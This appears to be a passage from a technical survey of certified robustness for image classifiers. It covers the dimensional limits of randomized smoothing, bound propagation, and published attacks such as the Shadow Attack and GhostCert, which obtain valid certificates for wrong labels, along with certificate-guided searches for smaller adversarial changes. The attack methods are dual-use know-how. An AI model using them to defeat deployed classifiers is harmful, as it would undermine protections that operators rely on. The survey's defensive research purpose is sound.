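1. Take the cloud of noisy copies around an image and shift it by a permitted perturbation. If the two clouds overlapped too little, some base classifier could tell them apart, and the smoothed prediction would change. The clouds must therefore overlap by a minimum amount that depends on δ.
2. Look only at the noise along the direction of the shift. If it is narrow compared with the length of the shift, the clouds separate. The noise must therefore be wide in that direction, in proportion to the shift.
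3. The farthest points of the Lp ball lie at an L2 distance of ε·d^(1/2−1/p). Blum and colleagues found at least d/2 perpendicular directions that reach this far. The noise must be wide along each of them, and Pythagoras's theorem adds up the total.
4. To show that the noise cannot hide in a few pixels, remove the noisiest one, apply the argument to the rest, and repeat.

In the L-infinity case, the variance grows in proportion to dε². For ε = 8/255, dε² is 3.0 on CIFAR-10 and 148 on ImageNet, which correspond to standard deviations of 1.7 and 12.2. These figures leave out the constant, which makes a large difference. Blum and colleagues prove an average variance of at least dε²(1−δ)/(800δ²). If the leading label has 90% of the votes and its rival 10%, then δ = 0.8 and the proven minimum standard deviation on ImageNet is only 0.24, a noise level at which networks work well. The theorem shows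 how fast the noise must grow with d, but by itself it does not rule out certifying 8/255 on ImageNet for images with such clear votes.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, obtained a much sharper limit for a narrower class of noise. They assumed that every pixel value receives independent noise from the same symmetric distribution with standard deviation σ. Their proof uses a base classifier that adds up all the pixel values and compares the sum with a threshold. Independent noises partly cancel, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. An attacker who adds ε to every value moves the sum by εd, with no cancellation. The attacker's shift therefore overtakes the noise once ε exceeds roughly σ/√d. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, turns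 this into an explicit bound. When the leading label has at least half the votes, nobody can certify an Lp radius larger than

σ / (2√2 · d^(1/2−1/p)) · (1/√(1−p_A) + 1/√p_B).

With σ = 0.5 and votes split 90% to 10%, no noise of this kind can guarantee an L-infinity radius above 5.1 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 or 0.74 on ImageNet. Gaussian noise guarantees 2.9 and 0.42. An ImageNet prediction with these votes therefore cannot be guaranteed to survive a change of even one brightness level per pixel value. Protecting it against a change of 8 levels would require σ to be at least 5.4.

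The bound becomes loose when nearly all the votes agree. Kumar and colleagues proved a tighter bound for a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian. At p_A = 0.9999, it is about 3.3 times the radius that Gaussian noise certifies. Some alternatives are far worse than Gaussian noise. If the noise in each value is uniform between −b and b, the certified L-infinity radius stays below 2b/d. On ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.5, that limit is 0.003 of a brightness level.

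Both results assume that the noise has the same distribution around every image. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) lets the distribution vary from image to image in any way. Its bound applies to smoothing schemes that meet two conditions. First, if a label gets at least 1/2 + s of the votes at one image, it must get at least half the votes at every image within distance ε. Second, for any two images at least 1 apart, some base classifier must have vote shares that differ by at least ℓ between them. If s is small compared with ℓ, the radius ε can be at most a constant times d^(1/p−1/2) for the Lp norm with p above 2, and at most a constant for the L2 norm.

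Yang and colleagues treat smoothing as a map from each image to a cloud of noisy copies. The clouds of nearby images must overlap, but a classifier must be able to tell the clouds of distant images apart. Suppose changing one pixel value from black to white moves the cloud far enough to be detectable. Changing all d values by the same amount, with random signs, then moves the cloud about √d times as far, yet both changes have size 1 in the L-infinity norm. To keep the clouds overlapping, the attacker's change to all the values must be about √d times smaller. Yang and colleagues make this exact using cotype, which measures how the length of a sum of vectors with random signs grows. The limit on the L-infinity radius is 1/√d times a constant that they do not calculate. Without the constant, this is 4.6 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and 0.66 on ImageNet.

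Changing the shape of the noise helps with the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes to the input. At an L1 radius of 4.0, Yang and colleagues certified 25% of ImageNet images with uniform noise, compared with 14% for the earlier method, which used Laplace noise. For L2 and L-infinity on CIFAR-10, none of the distributions they tried did better than the Gaussian.

### How far the theorems reach

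The step from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet multiplies √d by seven. All three theorems imply that the L-infinity radius must then fall to a seventh or the noise must become seven times as strong. They do not rule out a classifier that works with seven times the noise. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, recall that Cohen and colleagues expected larger images to tolerate more noise. For example, suppose we replace each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image with a seven-by-seven block of identical pixels. A network can average each block, which cuts the noise to a seventh, so σ can be seven times as large with no loss of accuracy. The L2 radius then grows sevenfold and the L-infinity radius stays the same.

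This example violates the second condition of Yang and colleagues' theorem, so the theorem does not apply to it. That condition is strict in the L-infinity norm, although they call it very mild. Two images are a distance of 1 apart if a single value is black in one and white in the other, so the noise must be weak enough for some classifier to detect that one value, which a classifier that recognises dogs does not need to do. Blum and colleagues also go informally beyond their theorem when they conclude that the noise will eventually drown out the useful information in an image. Whether that conclusion holds depends on how much fine detail the task requires.

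On real datasets, larger images have not helped much. Li and colleagues observed in their double-sampling paper that the vote share of the correct label hardly varies between datasets, so the L2 radius stays about the same and the L-infinity radius shrinks. ImageNet photographs differ from CIFAR-10 images in more than size. They belong to a thousand classes, many of which differ only in small details, and this probably offsets much of the benefit of the extra pixels.

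Yang and colleagues proved their limit for two labels and left open whether a scheme designed for many labels could avoid it. Having more labels does not help current certificates, because they bound the most likely label and the second most likely label separately, and the limit also applies to that calculation.

The most important restriction on all three theorems is that they concern certificates that must hold for every base classifier with the same vote shares. A particular smoothed classifier may be robust well beyond its certified radius. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) studies this gap for noise spread uniformly over a ball. When an attacker shifts the ball, the standard certificate has to allow for the worst case wherever the shifted ball doesn't overlap the original. In high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies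 close to its surface, so even a small shift leaves little overlap. In 3,072 dimensions, a shift of a tenth of the radius leaves about 0.6%. For some sharply curved decision boundaries, the certificate therefore tends to zero as d grows, although the attack hardly changes the true vote share.

Ettedgui and colleagues also found signs of this gap in real networks. If the standard certificate were the best possible at an image, the correct label's share would have to fall as the ball of noise grew. When they slightly enlarged the ball around correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, the share rose for nearly half of them. A certificate that used more information about the network could give those images a larger radius, although the test does not show how much larger.

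### Measuring more than the vote share

The defender can also use the gradient, which describes how fast the vote share changes as the input moves, and can estimate it by recording which noise vectors produced which votes. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that after Gaussian smoothing, the derivatives of all orders of the vote share at one point determine it everywhere. Someone who knew all these derivatives could calculate the exact region in which the leading label keeps a majority. The 2020 limits therefore cannot hold for certificates that use derivatives.

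Only the first derivative is practical, and it adds little in the L2 norm. Among all classifiers with a given vote share, the half-space behind the standard certificate has the steepest gradient. A smaller measured gradient rules out that half-space, and the worst remaining classifier returns the label only between two parallel boundaries. With p_A = 0.90 and σ = 0.5, a gradient of zero gives the largest gain, raising the radius from 0.64 to 0.82. With p_A = 0.99, the largest gain is 11%. Mohapatra and colleagues report substantial gains for the L1 norm and for attacks on a single colour channel, but smaller ones for general L2 attacks. Li and colleagues judged the L2 improvement marginal in practice and noted that it requires many samples. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) proves tight upper limits on the gain from gradient information.

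Li and colleagues instead counted votes under a second noise distribution. The half-space classifier that limits the standard certificate makes errors on short noise vectors as well as long ones. If the defender takes a second sample of only short noise vectors and the network gives the right label every time, the measurements rule out that half-space, and the certified radius can grow. The prediction still uses the original noise, so the second measurement does not reduce accuracy.

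They proved that this can restore the growth with image size. If the base classifier makes no errors on noise shorter than some fixed percentile of the usual lengths, the certified L2 radius is at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d. At ImageNet's size this would be 7.8σ, about twice the ceiling that sampling imposes on the standard method. The corresponding L-infinity radius is 0.02σ whatever the size of the image, or about 2.5 brightness levels at σ = 0.5. The proof also needs a modified Gaussian distribution whose samples vary more in length, since in high dimensions ordinary Gaussian samples are all almost equally long. No certified L2 radius for images can grow faster than √d, because pixel values have a limited range. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) derives a bound that appears to grow faster but, by its own analysis, is equivalent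 to the √d one.

Sampling removes most of this gain. The theorem requires a network that is never wrong on short noise, but from 50,000 correct answers in a row, Li and colleagues could conclude only that the network is right at least 99.985% of the time, at their confidence level. In their simulations, even this small uncertainty quickly suppressed the √d growth. On ImageNet, with the usual total of 100,000 samples, certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rose from 13.7% to 18.7% for a network trained on noisy images. Average gains were 2 to 5 percentage points on ImageNet and 2 to 3 on CIFAR-10. Ordinary Gaussian smoothing with the best training methods still did as well or slightly better. Li and colleagues attribute this to all existing training methods having been designed for the standard certificate.

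In principle, using more noise distributions can close the gap. Ettedgui and colleagues divide the space around an image into a grid of cells and measure the votes within each one. As the cells shrink, the certificate approaches the true robustness of the smoothed classifier. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension, and a grid with two cells per side would have about 10^925 cells for a CIFAR-10 image. Li and colleagues proved that for two labels, one extra distribution is enough if it covers exactly the region where the network returns one label, but finding that region is as hard as the original problem. Practical methods would need to know something about the shape of the decision boundary in advance.

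### Splitting the image in two

Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, and Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use this to divide an image into two. From every block of two by two pixels, one half-image takes the pixels on one diagonal and the other half-image takes the rest. A separate network classifies noisy copies of each half, and the system adds up the two sets of vote shares. If the correct label has shares p₁ and p₂, the certified radius for the whole image is

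R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

When each half's share equals the share that the whole image would have had, the radius is √2 times the ordinary one, a gain of 41%. This is because the attacker has to divide a fixed L2 budget between the halves, and an equal split of a budget of length r leaves only r/√2 for each.

Splitting an image increases the certified radius only if the network can classify half the pixels nearly as confidently as all of them. For a linear classifier that relies equally on all the pixels, the distance to the decision boundary is shorter by a factor of √2 in each half. The vote shares fall accordingly, and the certified radius does not change.

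In practice it helped by a few points in most settings. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet with the standard certificate and then with the new one. Consistency training rewards a network for giving the same answer on different noisy copies of an image.

| New certificate | Base classifier | L2 radius 0.5 | L2 radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second noise distribution (Li and colleagues) | Trained on noisy images | 47.0% → 48.4% | 33.2% → 35.3% |
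| | Consistency training | 49.8% → 52.4% | 36.8% → 39.3% |
| Two half-images (Xia and colleagues) | Trained on noisy images | 48.4% → 52.0% | 38.0% → 38.4% |
| | Consistency training | 54.0% → 58.4% | 42.2% → 44.1% |
| | Diffusion denoiser | 46.2% → 53.4% | 31.2% → 41.0% |

The comparison slightly favours the half-images, because Xia and colleagues tried them at four noise levels and ordinary smoothing at two. With noise training, they report accuracy at radius 2.0 of 21.0% for half-images and 0% for ordinary smoothing. The 0% arises only because the number of samples limits the certifiable radius to less than 2.0 at σ = 0.5. Cohen and colleagues certified 19% at radius 2.0 with ordinary smoothing by using σ = 1.0.

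Xia and colleagues say that the L2 radius of ordinary smoothing shrinks in proportion to 1/√d and that splitting slows this decline. Their plot sets σ = 1/√d, so the noise weakens as the images grow. At a fixed σ, the 1/√d factor appears only when the L2 radius is converted to an L-infinity radius. At σ = 0.5, splitting raises the ceiling on the L2 radius from 1.9 to 2.7, which on ImageNet raises the L-infinity equivalent from 1.25 to 1.8 brightness levels per value.

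### Some classes lose more than others

Strong noise also harms some classes much more than others. In their *Hidden Cost* experiments on CIFAR-10, Mohapatra and colleagues found that a smoothed network recognised 67% of cats and 92% of cars at σ = 0.12, and 22% of cats and 68% of ships at σ = 1.00. At σ = 3.00, accuracy was about 1% on the worst class and 41% on the best.

Mohapatra and colleagues trace the imbalance to the shape of the region in which the base classifier returns each label. Suppose it returns a label only inside a ball of radius R. Noise vectors have a typical length of σ√d, so once this is well above R, almost all noisy copies of even the central image land outside the ball, and the smoothed classifier never returns the label. They proved that with c classes this happens at the latest when σ exceeds R√(c/d). A region that extends to infinity can also shrink. If it fits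 inside a narrow enough cone, smoothing with enough noise moves its boundary away from the cone's tip. On CIFAR-10, this happens even for cones whose sides are up to 83° from their axis, close to the 90° of a half-space.

All images with pixel values from 0 to 1 fit inside a ball of radius √d/2. If a network assigns a label only to inputs inside that ball, no image can be certified for that label once σ reaches about 0.71. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless certified 12% of ImageNet images at radius 3.0 with σ = 1.0, so their network must have returned the right labels far outside the range of real images. One would expect this from a network trained on very noisy images.

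Training on noisy images reduces the imbalance without removing it. When Mohapatra and colleagues used σ = 0.5 to smooth a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, more than three quarters of the classes had zero accuracy, while one reached 98%. With noise training, class accuracies ranged from 46% to 84%. Using 10 or 25 noisy copies of each training image instead of one raised the worst class's accuracy to 51% or 52%, but using 50 lowered it to zero. They explain that noise training expands compact classes more than spread-out ones, which offsets the shrinkage at low noise levels but can let a few compact classes crowd out the rest at high ones.

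## Experiments that attack certified classifiers

If a classifier has a certified radius of 0.5 at some image, an attacker gains nothing by searching within that distance. Researchers who attack certified classifiers therefore look for label changes further out. Some also look for an altered image that gets the wrong label with a large certified radius.

The theorems allow an altered image to get a wrong label with a valid certificate. Suppose the original image has a certified radius R₁ for the correct label, and the altered image has a certified radius R₂ for a different one. The balls with these radii around the two images cannot overlap, because the classifier would have to give the shared points two labels, so the images must be at least R₁ + R₂ apart. If both radii are 0.5, the distance must be at least 1. An attacker who can move the image further than this without anyone noticing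 may get such a certificate.

### Wrong labels with valid certificates

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) built such an attack, the Shadow Attack, in *Breaking certified defenses*. Most attacks keep a change hard to see by limiting its norm. The Shadow Attack doesn't limit the norm, but penalises what makes a change conspicuous: abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, a large overall shift in brightness or colour, and different changes to the red, green and blue values. This produces a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas, which can have a very large L2 norm because it covers so many pixels.

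To obtain a certificate as well, the attack searches for a change that makes the network give the same wrong label to many noisy copies of the altered image. It tries different wrong labels and keeps the best result. In one example, a smoothed classifier labelled a black swan as a hook. The attack found an adversarial example for every image on which the classifier did not abstain, and a stricter version that could only lighten or darken pixels succeeded on 98.5%.

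The table gives the mean certified radii.

| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that attacked images get larger radii than natural ones on average, across their networks and noise levels. That holds on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. At σ = 1.00, the mean radius was 1.04 for natural photographs and 0.64 for attacked ones. The ImageNet search was much less thorough and might have missed larger radii. It tried only ten target classes, because trying all 999 wrong labels for each photograph would have taken too much computation. Even 0.64 is within one standard deviation of the natural mean, so many natural photographs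 have radii no larger than that.

They also attacked a CIFAR-10 network that Salman, Li and colleagues had adversarially trained for smoothing. At σ = 0.50, its mean certified radius was 0.60 on natural images and 0.65 on attacked ones. The training raised the radii for natural images but left those for attacked images as large as before.

The weakness extends beyond smoothing to CROWN-IBP, a deterministic method that certifies an L-infinity radius by bound propagation. Ghiasi and colleagues ran the Shadow Attack on 17 CIFAR-10 network designs, each trained for two radii. At radius 2/255, the larger networks certified the correct label for 46% of natural images on average, and a wrong label for 50% of attacked images. At 8/255, the figures were 29% and 33%. The smaller networks showed the same pattern. The paper's text gives a success rate of roughly 15% at 2/255, which does not match its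 table. When they aimed only for a wrong label, not a certificate, their failure rate was about 50% higher, so ordinary adversarial examples get far fewer certificates.

A later attack, GhostCert, needed much smaller changes. Vo, Haq and colleagues describe it in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*. It alters only the parts of a photograph that most influence the classifier, following the outlines of objects, and limits the L2 length of the change. For two ImageNet photographs with certified radii of 0.40 and 0.58, the Shadow Attack made changes of length 13.3 and 12.9, while GhostCert needed 4 and 6. Both altered photographs had a certified radius of 1.23, the highest possible with 1,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5, so the classifier apparently gave every copy the wrong label.

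GhostCert was also effective against stronger defences. On an ensemble of three networks at σ = 0.25, it obtained a certificate for a wrong label chosen in advance in more than 80% of cases, compared with just over 20% for the Shadow Attack. More noise made the attack harder. In a smaller test on 20 photographs at σ = 0.5, it never succeeded with a change of length 2 and succeeded on 30% with a change of length 10. DensePure, which removes noise with a diffusion model before classifying, was the most resistant of the three defences, but the attack still succeeded on 30% to 100% of photographs at σ = 0.25, depending on the length of the change allowed.

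Attacks succeed more often when any wrong label will do than when they must produce a chosen one, but the higher success rates are harder to interpret. The extended version of *Certified but Fooled!* counts an untargeted attack as successful whenever the classifier fails to certify the original label, including when it abstains. Targeted attacks are therefore better evidence of wrong certificates.

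Abstentions can also help an attacker. When Vo and colleagues tried to force a chosen label at σ = 0.5 with changes of length 2, a single smoothed network abstained on 84% of the photographs. The test used only 1,000 noisy copies, which makes the network abstain more readily than it would with 100,000. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) shows that an attacker who can interfere with training can plant a hidden trigger that, when added to an input, makes certification fail in almost all cases. A system that hands uncertified inputs to human operators therefore needs enough operators for its full load, not just for the few doubtful inputs in normal use.

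### Using the radius to find smaller changes

Certified radii can also help an attacker who wants the smallest possible change. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses them in two ways. While the label is still correct, no adversarial example can lie within the current certified radius, so the search can jump past it. Once the search has found an adversarial example, every point within its certified radius has the same wrong label, so the attacker can move back towards the original image by up to that distance and then repeat the step from the new point.

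They compared the new attack with four standard attacks, all aimed at the smoothed classifier rather than the base classifier. The closest competitor was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the network's error. For the new attack and PGD, they chose settings that gave small changes with a success rate above 90%, or the highest success rate if no setting exceeded 90%. Each cell gives the new attack first and PGD second. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

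| Dataset | σ | Success rate | Median L2 length | Median excess over the certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% / 91% | 2.02 / 2.17 | 82% / 96% |
| | 1.0 | 97% / 99% | 2.23 / 2.62 | 90% / 123% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% / 92% | 0.83 / 0.92 | 56% / 72% |
| | 1.0 | 96% / 99% | 1.26 / 1.46 | 56% / 77% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% / 82% | 1.14 / 2.05 | 127% / 211% |
| | 1.0 | 52% / 91% | 1.43 / 3.42 | 157% / 188% |

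On the two sets of small images, the new attack's changes were 7% to 15% shorter than PGD's, at similar success rates. It was also faster, taking 0.5 seconds per CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5, compared with 2.2 seconds for PGD. The other three attacks needed much longer changes, with medians from 2.4 to 4.0 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, although two of them, AutoAttack and DeepFool, were not tuned in the same way.

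The ImageNet gains look larger but are less certain. The medians cover only successful attacks, and the new attack succeeded on far fewer photographs than PGD. If it failed on the more robust ones, that alone would lower its median. Cullen and colleagues also used only 50 photographs to choose PGD's ImageNet settings, compared with the 500 they aimed for elsewhere, because their computing time was limited.

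The advantage also shrank on CIFAR-10 networks trained with MACER. At σ = 1.0, the new attack succeeded on 59% of images and PGD on 98%. These results are hard to interpret because the MACER networks had certified radii about a tenth of those in the main experiments, even though MACER is designed to enlarge them. In a limited test on an MNIST network certified by bound propagation, the new attack again had an advantage over PGD.

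Cullen and colleagues recommend that operators release only the predicted label and keep the radii and vote shares confidential. The vote shares matter because anyone who knows them and σ can calculate the radius. Even a guess at σ that was 50% too high shortened the changes in some conditions. However, the experiments don't measure how much secrecy would help, because the simulated attacker can already compute how the vote shares respond to each pixel, and can therefore work out unpublished radii. Secrecy would mainly hinder attackers who see only the system's outputs, and *Et Tu Certifications* does not test that case.

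Other researchers had already used certificates to strengthen attacks. Qu, Li and Wang (2023), in *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models*, attacked networks that label every pixel of an image separately. They calculated a certified radius for each pixel and concentrated the attack on the pixels with the smallest radii. This reduced the share of correctly labelled pixels by up to 50% more than PGD did. On one dataset, a change of L2 length 10 cut that share from 95% to 22%, even though the network used a defence with provable guarantees. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023) uses the smoothing theorem to guarantee that a wrong prediction persists across a distribution of altered inputs.

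### How much robustness lies beyond the radius

Since the certified radius is a lower bound, a smoothed classifier may resist much larger changes in practice. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, tested this with three decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label to find the decision boundary by trial and error. They attacked 200 ImageNet photographs with up to 2,000 queries each. The successful changes were on average at least 30 times as large as the certified radii.

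Most of that gap probably reflects the weakness of the attacks. When Maho and colleagues used full knowledge of the base network to choose a direction for one photograph, the smoothed label changed at a distance only about 4.0 beyond where the base network's label changed. *Et Tu Certifications* used stronger noise and found a median successful change of 1.14 on ImageNet, or 127% more than the certified radius. The networks and photographs differ, so the comparison is rough, but an attacker with more information clearly finds much smaller changes.

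Large certified radii require strong noise and many noisy copies, but these settings unexpectedly did not work best against the decision-based attacks. Stronger noise lowered accuracy without adding much robustness, and a network trained on noisy images did no better than an ordinary one smoothed with less noise. Fewer copies worked better because the classifier's answers then vary at random near the boundary. All three attacks locate the boundary by repeatedly halving an interval, and random answers disrupt that search. An attacker who can compute gradients doesn't depend on this step, so using fewer copies may not help against one.

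The results of *Et Tu Certifications* also limit how much a better proof could increase the certified radius. For a typical successfully attacked CIFAR-10 image, the nearest label change lies between 1 and 1.56 times the certified radius, so no sound method could certify beyond that upper limit for the same smoothed classifier. On ImageNet, the upper limit is 2.27 times the certified radius at σ = 0.5. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from a loose certificate and how much from the attack missing closer adversarial examples.

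Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, identify two reasons why the certificate is loose. The first is statistical: the formula with both p_A and p_B can certify an image even when the leading label has less than half the votes, but it needs valid bounds for every label at once. With a thousand classes, the permitted error of 0.1% has to cover a thousand bounds, so each must be very conservative. They group the rare labels together so that only a few bounds are needed. The second reason is that the standard certificate allows for a base classifier whose output changes arbitrarily fast, while the outputs of networks trained on noise change more gradually. They derive a larger radius by assuming a limit on the rate of change, but the proof then holds only if the network satisfies that limit.

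*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that robustness under attack exceeded certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. The two figures are not directly comparable. The attacks were limited in L-infinity norm, while the certificates used an L2 radius of the same numerical value. The robustness figure also excluded inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack, which certified accuracy counted as failures. Because of these differences, which the paper notes, its explanation that 200 noisy copies give cautious bounds can account for only part of the gap.

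### Can a certificate show that an input is clean?

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that people expect the wrong thing from a certificate, which gives a radius within which the predicted label does not change. If the input is clean, the nearest input with a different label may be an adversarial example. If someone has already altered the input, the nearest input with a different label may have the correct label or another wrong one. The classifier calculates the radius the same way in each case, so the radius cannot show which case applies. They call this the paradox of "detection without distinction" and warn that users will read more security into the word "guaranteed" than the mathematics supports.

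Every certificate in these experiments remained true. The certificate for the altered swan guarantees only that nearby images also get the label "hook", and they do. Ghiasi et al. and Vo et al. both acknowledge this, although they call the certificates "spoofed". Certified accuracy is also unaffected, because it counts only correctly labelled inputs.

A certificate can be informative even when the input may have been attacked. Suppose a received photograph has a certified radius of 1.14 and the attacker could not have changed it by more than 1.0. The original photograph then lies inside the certified ball, so the attack did not change the label. This conclusion depends on the limit of 1.0. One of the altered photographs from the Shadow Attack had a certified radius of 1.14, but the attacker had changed it by 13.3.

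The reply defends the theorems and the benchmark figures, but people could still misunderstand what a certificate guarantees. *Breaking certified defenses* itself first describes certificates as guarantees that nobody has manipulated the input, and only later restricts this to small changes in the chosen norm. If specialists use that shorthand, an operator who sees a large radius beside a prediction may well take it as a sign that the prediction is correct.

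### Four ways a true certificate fails to protect

The simplest attacks change the input by more than the certified radius. GhostCert changed a photograph by an L2 distance of 4 when the certified radius was 0.40. A larger certified radius would help here, but a better proof can extend it only as far as the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. Extending it further requires a more robust classifier.

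A certificate can also use the wrong norm for the attack. Changing a single value in a CIFAR-10 image by 9 brightness levels moves the image outside an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, although the change has an L2 length of only 0.035. A change of 8 levels in every value stays inside that ball but exceeds the certified L2 radius of most images. Enlarging the radius is a poor remedy, because an L-infinity certificate that covers one value going from black to white needs a radius of 1. That ball contains every possible image, so the classifier would have to give all images the same label.

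If a classifier mislabels an unaltered photograph, the certificate guarantees that small changes cannot correct the mistake. An attacker can also change what an image shows without changing the predicted label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) calls such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples and demonstrates a trade-off between resisting them and resisting ordinary adversarial examples. If the certified ball contains an image whose correct label differs from the certified one, the classifier will misclassify that image. A ball with a larger radius is more likely to contain such an image.

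Finally, the certified radius is an unreliable attack detector. In the Shadow Attack figures for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50, the radii have a mean of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.23 for natural images, and 0.65 and 0.14 for attacked ones. If both were roughly normally distributed, a random attacked image would have a larger radius than a random natural image about three times out of four. An operator who flagged small radii, assuming that attacked inputs lie close to a decision boundary, would therefore flag mainly natural images. On ImageNet at σ = 1.00, the natural image would also have the larger radius about three times out of four, which reverses the CIFAR-10 result. The operator would not know in advance whether to flag small radii or large ones, and an attacker who knew the threshold could aim for a radius that would not be flagged.

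## Measured guarantees without noise: bound propagation and Lipschitz networks

A certificate computed from the network's weights has no sampling error, unlike one based on counting votes on noisy copies of the input. Bound propagation computes ranges that contain every value the network can take over the perturbation set. Lipschitz networks have layers that limit how far a change in the input can move the label scores. These methods do better than smoothing against small changes to every pixel of a small image, but worse on full-size photographs.

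### Passing ranges through a network

Most of the networks in this section alternate linear layers, which compute weighted sums of their inputs, with the ReLU function, which replaces negative sums with zero. Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with a range for each input value, such as 100 to 116 for a pixel at brightness 108 that an attacker can change by up to 8 levels. It then computes a range for every value in each successive layer, up to the label scores. A weighted sum is highest when the inputs with positive weights are at the top of their ranges and those with negative weights are at the bottom. If the correct label's lead over each other label is positive throughout its range, no permitted change can alter the prediction.

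These ranges always contain the true values, but they may be too wide. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x, has outputs between 0 and 1 when x is between −1 and 1. IBP gives each ReLU the range 0 to 1 and adds the two ranges to get 0 to 2. An output of 2 would require x to be both 1 and −1, but IBP does not track that both terms depend on the same x.

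Linear relaxation keeps that information by bounding each ReLU with a straight line in terms of x. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, ReLU(z) is never above the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), whose height is u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both terms, so

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When we add the two bounds, x cancels and leaves 1, the true maximum.

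Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a lower bound on the ReLU. Using the same slope for both terms gives a lower bound of 0, which is exact. A slope of 1 for the first and 0 for the second gives x, which can be as low as −1. α-CROWN, a widely used method, therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to make the final bound as tight as it can.

### Splitting the problem into cases

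Even the best linear bounds can be too loose to prove a true statement. The function ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½) is zero up to x = 0, rises to ½ at x = ½ and falls back to zero at x = 1. For x between −1 and 1, its maximum is ½, but the best upper bound from linear relaxation is 0.75. The method therefore cannot certify that the output stays below 0.6, although it does.

Branch and bound deals with this by splitting a ReLU into its two cases. When x is negative, both terms are zero and so is the output. When x is between 0 and 1, the first ReLU returns x, and relaxing only the second gives an upper bound of ½. The output is below 0.6 in both cases, which completes the proof. A verifier keeps splitting the unproved cases, drops each one it proves, and stops when none remain or when it finds an input that breaks the requirement.

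Each further split can double the number of cases, so 30 ReLUs that can each be on either side of zero may give more than a billion combinations. Most inputs need far fewer, because one split often settles many cases, but the worst case is still exponential, consistent with the NP-completeness of complete verification. The tool α,β-CROWN reduces the work by adding the conditions from each split to its linear bounds, so a GPU can bound many cases in parallel.

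### Why the bounds loosen

A larger perturbation set loosens the bounds at each ReLU. If a ReLU's input stays between 0.2 and 0.4, the function is a straight line over that range and relaxation adds no error. If the input can vary between −r and r, the upper line lies r/2 above the ReLU at zero, so doubling the range doubles this gap. As the attacker's budget grows, the error at each ReLU whose range includes zero grows, and more ReLUs have such ranges, which gives branch and bound more cases to split.

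The bounds also get looser with depth. Suppose a layer turns the pair (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2), so that applying it twice returns the original pair. If a and b both lie between −1 and 1, IBP gives a range of ±1.41 after one layer, ±2 after two and ±32 after ten, although after ten layers the true values are back where they started. Linear relaxation handles this example exactly, because it multiplies the layers together before computing a range. But in a network with ReLUs, each upper line depends on l and u, which come from the bounds on earlier layers. If those bounds are too wide, the later lines are looser than necessary, and the errors build up from layer to layer.

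### Training networks that a verifier can handle

The looseness depends on the weights, so training can reduce it. This matters because a network can resist attacks and still be very hard to certify, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) show in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 for L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, and it classified 42.0% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Yet α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are too few to support the paper's claim that the certified accuracy is close to zero.

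Certified training puts the bounds into the training objective. While adversarial training reduces the error on the worst altered images an attack can find, IBP training reduces the largest error the intervals allow, which favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. CROWN-IBP, one of the targets of the Shadow Attack, uses intervals for the inner layers and a linear relaxation for the final scores.

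Melis and colleagues review several studies in which training with linear relaxations consistently produced worse networks than training with plain intervals, even though linear relaxations give tighter bounds. One proposed reason is that tighter bounds make the objective discontinuous and harder to optimise. Training with intervals also produces networks on which interval bounds are fairly tight.

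Plain IBP training costs a lot of ordinary accuracy, because it penalises the network for wide ranges even when the true outputs hardly vary. Newer methods combine the intervals with attacks:

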